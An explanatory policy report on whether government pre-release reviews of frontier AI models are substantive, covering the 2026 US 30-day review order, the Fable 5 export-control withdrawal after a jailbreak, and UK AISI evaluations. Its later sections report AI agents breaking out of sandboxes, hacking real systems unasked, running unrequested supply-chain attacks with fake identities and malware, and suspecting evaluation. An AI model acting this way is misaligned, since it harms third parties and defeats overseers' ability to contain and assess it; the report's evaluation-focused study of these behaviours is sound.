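# Government Review of AI Models Before Release: Rigorous Evaluation or Box-Ticking?

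## What a government review before release is, and when it is only a formality

A pre-release review is an examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, by a government or on its behalf, before the public can use it. The idea comes from older industries, where aviation authorities certify aircraft designs, medicines agencies license drugs and nuclear regulators license reactors. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the American versions of all three as templates for what they call approval regulation, in which a company must show through testing and analysis that its product is safe before a regulator lets it onto the market. Reviews of AI models take several forms. Some governments test models that companies hand over, some require a filing, and some legislators have proposed compulsory reviews with a deadline.

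Government review before release concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term, can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that also writes software and plans experiments, but not a chess program. Sources differ on where the frontier ends. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include anything no more than a year behind the state of the art, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for the computing power used in training. The choice between capability and computing power matters when writing a rule, because a developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, but nobody knows what a model can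 do until someone has tested it. Under a capability definition, the developer's own tests may therefore determine whether the government can run any.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To measure capability, a tester might give the model a mock company network and see how far it gets in breaking in. To study behaviour, they might set a long task with an easy way to cheat and watch whether the model takes it. To test safeguards, they might spend several days trying to talk the model into giving help that it should refuse. When a tester finds nothing, how informative that result is depends on how hard they looked. There is little agreement about how much effort is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the field's lack of a stable scientific consensus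 to how quickly the technology changes.

### The five parts of a review window

A review window is the fixed period before release in which the government may examine a model, such as the 30 days in the American order of June 2026. Every window has five parts, even if the drafters didn't write them all down: who must submit a model, who tests it, how long the testers have, what they may decide, and what happens if time runs out.

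The rule on who must submit also has to specify what they submit. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If the rule covers only the first release, every later version can be released on the basis of a review of an earlier one. They also point out that a model can do harm without being released to the public, for instance while its developer uses it internally. A review that begins shortly before release comes too late to prevent that harm.

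The testers may be government staff, outside contractors, or, under an arrangement known as delegation, the company's own employees. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies that check "their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They want outside auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. The same concern applies to a government laboratory that runs only the tests a developer suggests.

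A law can easily set a review period, but its length is hard to interpret without knowing how much of that time reviewers can use. Thirty days with full access from the first morning allows more testing than thirty days of which reviewers spend twenty waiting for a working login. Mark and Scher worry about the opposite problem, that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI development. A fixed review period is one way to address that.

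Reviewers may have the power to block a release, delay it or attach conditions to it, or they may only be able to give advice or receive documents. A company may still follow advice, especially if the reviewers can publish it.

If the review window ends without a decision, the law's default on expiry determines whether the model is released, refused or reviewed for longer. This default may matter little for an agency with plenty of staff, but it determines the outcome in many cases when an agency is overloaded. If the default is release, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the reviewers wait. If it is refusal, an official can block a model by doing nothing and never has to give a reason. Extension avoids both problems, but the deadline may then have little effect.

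### Two questions that expose a formality

In a box-ticking review, people complete every step, but the result could hardly have changed the decision. A substantive review can find a serious fault if there is one, and that finding has consequences.

A recent case shows how much the answer to the first question depends on terms set before the work begins. In July 2026, autonomous agents built by the AI company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven pre-agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. This inquiry followed an incident, but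 a reviewer can face all the same limits before a release. Capable people can learn a lot in six days, but they are unlikely to discover a fault that lies outside all seven questions.

Goyal and colleagues also tried to measure what an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to play the auditor, then varied how far each could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The answer depended on the fault:

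- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the model's insides.
- To catch a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to the insides was decisive.
- To detect lies told by four large language models, the first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial, while more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly.

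The first two experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a frontier model. The general lesson, that access sufficient to find one kind of fault can be useless for finding another, is more robust. As further evidence, the paper cites an auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only the customer interface did not.

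A review can find a serious weakness in a model and still fail if nothing changes as a result. This can happen when the company has already announced its launch date and the testers have no power to delay it. The change need not be a refusal to allow the release. A repair, a smaller release, stronger safeguards or a public warning would also count. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that analyses DNA evidence, argues that an audit should not end with a thorough performance analysis, because its purpose is accountability. The study also describes how audits of AI hiring tools in New York City can comply with the city's law and still be incomplete assessments of bias.

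The outcome of a single review shows little about whether the review was substantive, because a sound model would pass either a substantive review or a box-ticking one. To tell them apart, one has to ask what would have happened to a bad model.

### Why honest people end up with ceremonies

Sociologists have an explanation for empty reviews that doesn't depend on cynicism. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt departments, rules and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Organisations gain legitimacy by adopting them. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner against charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

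The expected procedures often get in the way of the work. On this account, organisations cope by decoupling the two. They keep the formal structure for show, let the actual work proceed separately, and avoid looking closely at whether the two match. Because an inspection might reveal the gap, such organisations "minimize and ceremonialize inspection and evaluation", in the paper's words.

Meyer and Rowan claimed that outsiders, including accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies, go along with the ceremony. They accept credentials and vague goals at face value because doing so makes for a steadier relationship than inspection would. A regulator and a company can therefore both prefer a review that is not too thorough, without anyone lying or even noticing.

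Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations to rely most on ceremony where their products are hard to appraise. A customer or a government can inspect a car and discredit it, but would find it much harder to discredit a high school graduate. The safety of a frontier model is also hard to appraise, at least while experts disagree about how to measure it, so AI is a likely place for decoupled reviews. That is an inference from a theory, though, and the 1977 paper only offers propositions and suggests how to test them. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether ceremonial organisations do worse overall, and they acknowledged that shared ceremony can commit people to acting in good faith and making things work behind the scenes.

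Twenty years later, in *The audit society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1997) set out to explain the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. He argued that checks produce comfort. A clean report reassures the people who receive it, and may do so even if the checker learned little. Maltby (2007) rejected this diagnosis in the title of her working paper, *There is no such thing as audit society*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) took up criticisms of his thesis, including the question of how the effects he described persist and change, which he answered with a model of how the audit trail itself shapes organisations. The two theories give good reason to suspect any review that nobody has tried to make fail, but they cannot show that a particular review is only a formality.

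### When a sign-off displaces something better

An empty review might only waste effort. The more serious risk is that a formal sign-off replaces more rigorous testing, scrutiny or liability. These problems often occur together, but they are distinct. Even a good government test can replace a great deal of other work if a developer decides that the government's month of testing makes its own six months unnecessary. An empty filing replaces nothing if everyone knows it is empty and nobody relies on it.

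Substitution can happen by three routes, one of which is through money and staff. A developer has a limited number of people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, and if they spend the last weeks before launch preparing documents for the reviewers, they have less time for testing. The government has the same problem when its few experts process submissions instead of investigating the model that worries them.

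Another route is reassurance, since customers, journalists and the company's own board may stop asking questions once a government has signed off. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. The sign-off may also protect the company when something goes wrong, either formally, if the law grants a liability shield, or informally. Meyer and Rowan observed that managers commission economic analyses that no one may read or believe, then use them after a failure to show that their procedures were prudent. A certificate from a government laboratory would serve that purpose far better than an economist's report.

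The last way a review can become a formality is by narrowing what developers test. Once a review has a list of required tests, developers assign staff and deadlines to those tests, and everything else becomes optional. If the list covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, a developer under pressure will drop its study of how the model behaves when it runs unattended for a week. The developer can then pass honestly while knowing less about its model than it would have without the review. Brundage and colleagues ask for protection against gaming of the criteria and for auditors who can adjust the scope as problems emerge. Both would help, although it is awkward to adjust the scope of a review that has a fixed time limit.

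### What a pass rate can and cannot tell

To find out whether a review is more than a formality, people tend to ask how many applicants it rejects. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't describe a real programme.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Review A catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. On average, it stops 4 dangerous models and 4.75 safe ones. It passes the other 91.25, of which 1 (about 1.1%) is dangerous. Review B catches 10% of the dangerous models and stops no safe ones. On average, it passes 99.5 models, of which 4.5 (about 4.5%) are dangerous. With no review, 5% of released models would be dangerous, so Review B barely reduces that share.

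The pass rates are 91% and 99.5%, but the lower rate does not show that a review is serious, as two more cases illustrate. In the first, officials stop 8.75% of all models by lottery, which also gives a pass rate of about 91%. In the second, developers who expect a tough review repair four of the five dangerous models before submitting them, and the reviewers then catch 80% of what is left without stopping any safe model.

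| Case | Pass rate | Dangerous share of the models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Review A | 91% | 1.1% |
| Review B | 99.5% | 4.5% |
| Lottery | 91% | 5% |
| Tough review, developers repair first | 99.2% | 0.2% |

The lottery has the same pass rate as Review A but no benefit. The tough review has almost the same pass rate as the weak Review B, yet the models it passes are less than one-twentieth as likely to be dangerous. Most of its benefit comes from applicants fixing or withdrawing weak submissions before the reviewers see them. A high pass rate can therefore mean that a review catches nothing, that applicants fear it, or that they have learned exactly what the test contains and prepared only for that.

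Even a known catch rate would not settle which review is better. Compared with Review B, Review A keeps 3.5 more dangerous models from the public but also holds up 4.75 more safe ones. On these numbers, A is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. A model that could help someone build a weapon easily meets that condition, but a model whose worst fault is rudeness might not.

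A government can get better evidence, but it has to collect it deliberately. It can record what developers changed or withdrew because a review was coming, what they changed during the review, and which faults came to light after release. It can also give its reviewers a model with a fault known to the government but not to them, and count how often they find the fault. That would measure the catch rate directly, at least for faults of that kind.

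## The 30-day review window in the United States, 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It invites developers of frontier models to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release. Yet within four weeks of the signing, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch. The review process did not exist yet, because the agencies responsible for it only finished designing it in August.

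### How 90 days became 30

The order grew out of alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026. It could find highly complicated software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic claimed that it had found thousands. Attackers and defenders can both use such a model, so it matters who gets it first. If a bank or a hospital does, its staff can patch the vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Early government access is therefore useful even if nobody assesses whether the model is safe to release, and much of the order is about giving defenders this head start.

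A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the draft and the final text by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, complaining of "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June had a 30-day limit, which the law firm A&O Shearman described as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

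According to these accounts, the 30-day figure came from bargaining, and none includes an estimate of how long it takes to test a frontier model. Thirty days might still be enough, but it would be a mistake to treat the figure as a technical judgement.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
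2. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
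5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

Cyber capability alone determines which models are covered. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The order requires only one test, the benchmarking that determines whether a model is covered. For the 30-day window, the order provides for access, confidentiality, and protection of the developer's intellectual property. It does not require officials to run any particular test, write a report or reach a finding. They may well do all of these things, but they would also comply if they spent the month only studying how to use the model for defence.

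The text sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so two days of access would satisfy it. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. A developer could therefore give officials more than a month before the public release if partners have the model for several weeks before everyone else.

The order sets no default outcome for when the review window expires, because it does not require the government to make a decision. The developer is as free to release the model on the first day as on the thirty-first. Section 3(c) states explicitly that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration gave up little by including this clause, since it could not lawfully have created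 such a requirement without an existing or new statute from Congress.

The clause is also narrower than it looks, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves any powers that other laws already give federal departments, and one department used such a power ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 was the more capable version, and Claude Fable 5 was the public one, with safeguards that limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks.

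At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to switch off both versions for every customer to ensure compliance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

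The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and described the problem as narrow. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

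On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Commerce lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access began to return on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It had also added a new classifier to screen for prohibited uses. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

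This episode did start with a test result, but the people who broke the safeguards worked for Amazon, and Fable 5 was already on the market. If any federal agency had examined the model before its release, it had either missed the jailbreak or judged it acceptable.

Commerce acted at its own discretion, with no published threshold for how easy or how harmful a jailbreak has to be before it withdraws a model. Such a threshold would be useful, because determined testers can probably find some jailbreak in most models, and a developer needs to know which ones will cost it three weeks of sales. The terms of return were negotiated. The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the fault Amazon had found, but it covers only one known technique and is little guide to how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

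### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but began with what it called a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. It said that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that it was limiting the launch at their request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced this as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. These statements and the Axios report appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

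*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, is blunter about the request, describing pressure from the administration and a group of users that the federal government had vetted.

None of the statements that Conner quotes mentions a failed test, a threshold that GPT-5.6 had crossed, or a change that OpenAI made during the twelve days. Officials may have tested the model hard and found nothing, found a fault that OpenAI quietly fixed, or spent the time arguing about what to do. The public evidence suggests that officials used their discretion, and OpenAI's competitors could learn nothing from the case about how to prepare a model for release.

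Both episodes had consequences that a formality would not have produced. Anthropic lost its flagship product for 18 days and brought it back with a stronger safeguard, and OpenAI had to start with a much smaller launch than it wanted.

A substantive review must also be able to find serious faults, but there is little evidence that this one can. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted on a jailbreak that someone else had discovered. That was sensible, but it doesn't show that federal testers would have found the jailbreak themselves. No fault is on record in the GPT-5.6 case.

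### The framework that nobody may read

The agencies completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep it secret. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

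Accounts differ on who had seen the framework. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing, that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. The reports can both be right if the draft left out many details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the chip company Nvidia also sent staff to the briefing. Most smaller companies and developers of open models were not invited.

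Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings, mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer keeps its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, neither of which the framework clearly defines. During the 30 days, the models are kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it. At the meetings, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they intend to release.

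Asking developers to submit a nearly finished model involves a trade-off. A nearly finished model is the right thing to test, because results from an early version may not apply to the product people end up using. But a developer that submits one has probably set a launch date, and will find it expensive to fix anything serious in the time left.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within a day when Commerce wanted it withdrawn, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. For open models, only a review before release can prevent harm. The framework leaves them out and, according to Axios' sources, explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. There may be good reasons for this, such as the value of open models to researchers and small firms, but the administration has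 not had to explain them because the document is secret.

Secrecy also makes it hard to hold the reviewers to any standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned clients that classification may let the government expand or narrow the scope of its review without public notice. The administration has an argument for classifying the benchmarks. A developer that knows the exact tests can train its model to score just below the threshold, and an enemy could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. This argument supports classifying the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the rules on how long officials keep a model, who can see it, or how a developer can contest a designation.

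The secrecy may reduce participation. Companies worried that firms outside the briefing would decline to take part because they did not know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Groups on the left, such as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, and on the right, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress could not write good law on frontier AI without knowing what the executive branch was already doing. *Left-right coalition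 seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued earlier that month under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the framework and the legal authority behind it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

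### Is it a licence?

Under the order, companies choose whether to take part in the review, officials cannot refuse a release, and nobody has to publish a finding, so the review appears to have no consequences. But someone relying only on the order's text in early June would have wrongly predicted that the government would leave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 alone.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a better prediction when Trump signed the order, arguing that it would amount to compulsory licensing in practice. By 26 June he thought he had been right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. In his view, the administration did not know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

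Conner reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps did. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He says the export controls made this possible because every other developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. He also describes two hypothetical ways a president could abuse the arrangement. An administration could secretly give early access to only one party's national committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

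Conner's disagreement with the administration is mostly about rules. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

Whether this was licensing depends on what would have happened to a developer that refused. Under a licensing system, a developer that launches without permission breaks the law. OpenAI would not have broken the executive order by opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Commerce had just shown that it could use export controls to take a model off the market in an evening, and section 5 of the order left that power intact. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note, though he has no statement from the company to prove it. The timing makes it hard to believe that OpenAI ignored the precedent.

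The two cases differ, however, because Commerce acted against Fable 5 after researchers had demonstrated a specific fault, and there is no evidence that it would have done the same to a model without one. The evidence therefore doesn't establish a general licensing system. It supports the weaker conclusion that the government can get a delay when it asks for one, and that a developer would take a serious risk by refusing. A company planning a launch may see little difference between this and licensing, but it is arguably worse for the quality of the review, since an agency that refuses a licence usually has to give reasons that someone can check.

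The most favourable reading is that the order is a reasonable beginning. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* acknowledges that section 3(c) rules out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. But it sees the government's own benchmark as groundwork for a future compulsory system, and as a stronger basis for one than President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This view has some merit, because legislators who want to regulate dangerous models need a way to identify them, and agencies can only develop one by testing real models. A voluntary scheme lets them begin within months. The industry's complaints in August were mainly requests to know what the review involved, which also suggests that many companies could accept one.

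The weakness of this reading is that no one outside the government knows how good the benchmark is. If its tests are poor, a later statute that adopts them would make poor tests compulsory. Stratfor instead worries that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The framework may worsen this problem by excluding open models, because it delays closed models while open ones, including those from China, remain available.

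### The autumn releases and the Super Intelligence Force

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the finished framework applied to the major releases that followed, because the order does not require anyone to announce that a review began, ended or found a fault. OpenAI started a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Officials may have asked for the phases, as they did with GPT-5.6, or OpenAI may have chosen them itself.

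Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, tested the underlying model before release, as did the outside organisations Frontier Design and METR. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists these three testers and no American agency. An American agency may still have seen the model, since the participants disclose little, but the public knows more about British involvement in this American release than about American involvement.

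The order's definition of a covered model includes cyber capability but not willingness to break out of a restricted environment, and Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 show why a reviewer would want to know both. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one test, and Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Another test gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. Most of the tasks could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the model that Commerce had restricted in June. The newer model therefore looks more dangerous in its capability but far less willing to break out. Reviewers would have to treat that improvement with some caution,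 because the 5.2 models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed later in November. In the system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks that developers publish at launch, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI also classifies it as the first model it has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A closed model with that cybersecurity rating would presumably meet the NSA's threshold, wherever it lies, but the public can read only OpenAI's threshold, which OpenAI applied itself.

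Meanwhile, on 4 October, Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials. The body has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and to recommend what role the government should play in oversight, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its report is therefore due in early February 2027.

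The Force's early work has concentrated on incidents after release. Clayton announced on 17 October that a central priority was to settle how companies report these incidents, and that the Force was considering making reporting mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that he cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Neither Townhall nor MeriTalk mentions any change to the 30-day window.

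Mandatory incident reports could still help show whether the review window works, if the government compared them with its reviewers' conclusions about the same models.

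## What government testers find in the time they have

The two best-known government testers of frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both depend on developers to hand over models voluntarily. UK AISI has published enough of its work to show how a government evaluation runs and what it can find. CAISI also published its results until Trump administration officials told it to stop in June 2026.

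### How an evaluation runs

A thorough review needs access to a model both with and without its safeguards, such as classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Customers use the model with the safeguards on, and testers need that version to find out whether the safeguards work. To find out how dangerous the model could be, testers also need a version with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

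One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can distort a score. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The refusals came from the model's own training, so switching off external classifiers would not have removed them. OpenAI ran this test itself, but a government tester would have the same difficulty deciding whether Astra had reached the 80% threshold.

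The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, try different instructions, and let it work for long enough. They measure the work in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still getting better at simulated attacks at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so testers using a lower limit would have underestimated it.

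Most of the scores come from task suites. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Computers can run these tasks many times and compare one model with another. But a suite becomes less reliable once models have seen the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI was worried enough about this problem that it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A government that wrote its tests into a regulation would struggle to replace them that quickly.

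Experts also attack the model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. In 2025, CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and showed that an attack using them worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises OpenAI's account, adds that UK AISI had been attacking the company's biological safeguards every week since May, with access to non-public tools. This is good evidence of substantive testing, but it came from a continuing relationship, and a single examination before launch might not produce the same results.

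The testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government claims that UK AISI has tested more than 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Outsiders can rarely check this. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, the minister declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

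### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated network

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington, and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

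Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps together. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

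The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company because it had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

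Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The result is still strong evidence that the model can complete the attack.

UK AISI did not publish how many days it had for the test, a figure that would help governments set review periods. It also did not publish whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards for the test. UK AISI measured a capability, and someone else has to decide whether that capability makes the model too dangerous to release.

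### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks nobody requested

Testers also need to know what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack. UK AISI learned this by accident in July 2026, during cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two models. OpenAI attributes two of these actions to GPT-5.6 Sol.

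UK AISI gave the agents generous access in these tests. It disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers and provided a live internet connection so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI disclosed that some of the agents' actions were aimed at real people and organisations. The agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the open internet. UK AISI considers this a possible cause of the incident.

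The institute later studied this kind of behaviour in a simulation, testing whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, would carry out supply-chain attacks. A supply-chain attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra's actions included creating fake identities and pushing malware into simulated code repositories, Forkast reports.

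OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. It ran both models on more than 54,000 tasks based on its employees' coding work and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results can be right, since ordinary coding gives a model much less reason to attack someone than a hacking exercise does. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was the better behaved model. This supports Brundage and colleagues' view that outsiders should choose their own measures.

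UK AISI published its study on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI knew the result when the rollout began, because it included the supply-chain evaluation in the system card that accompanied the launch. It revised the card several times in September, but its revision log does not list this finding as a later addition.

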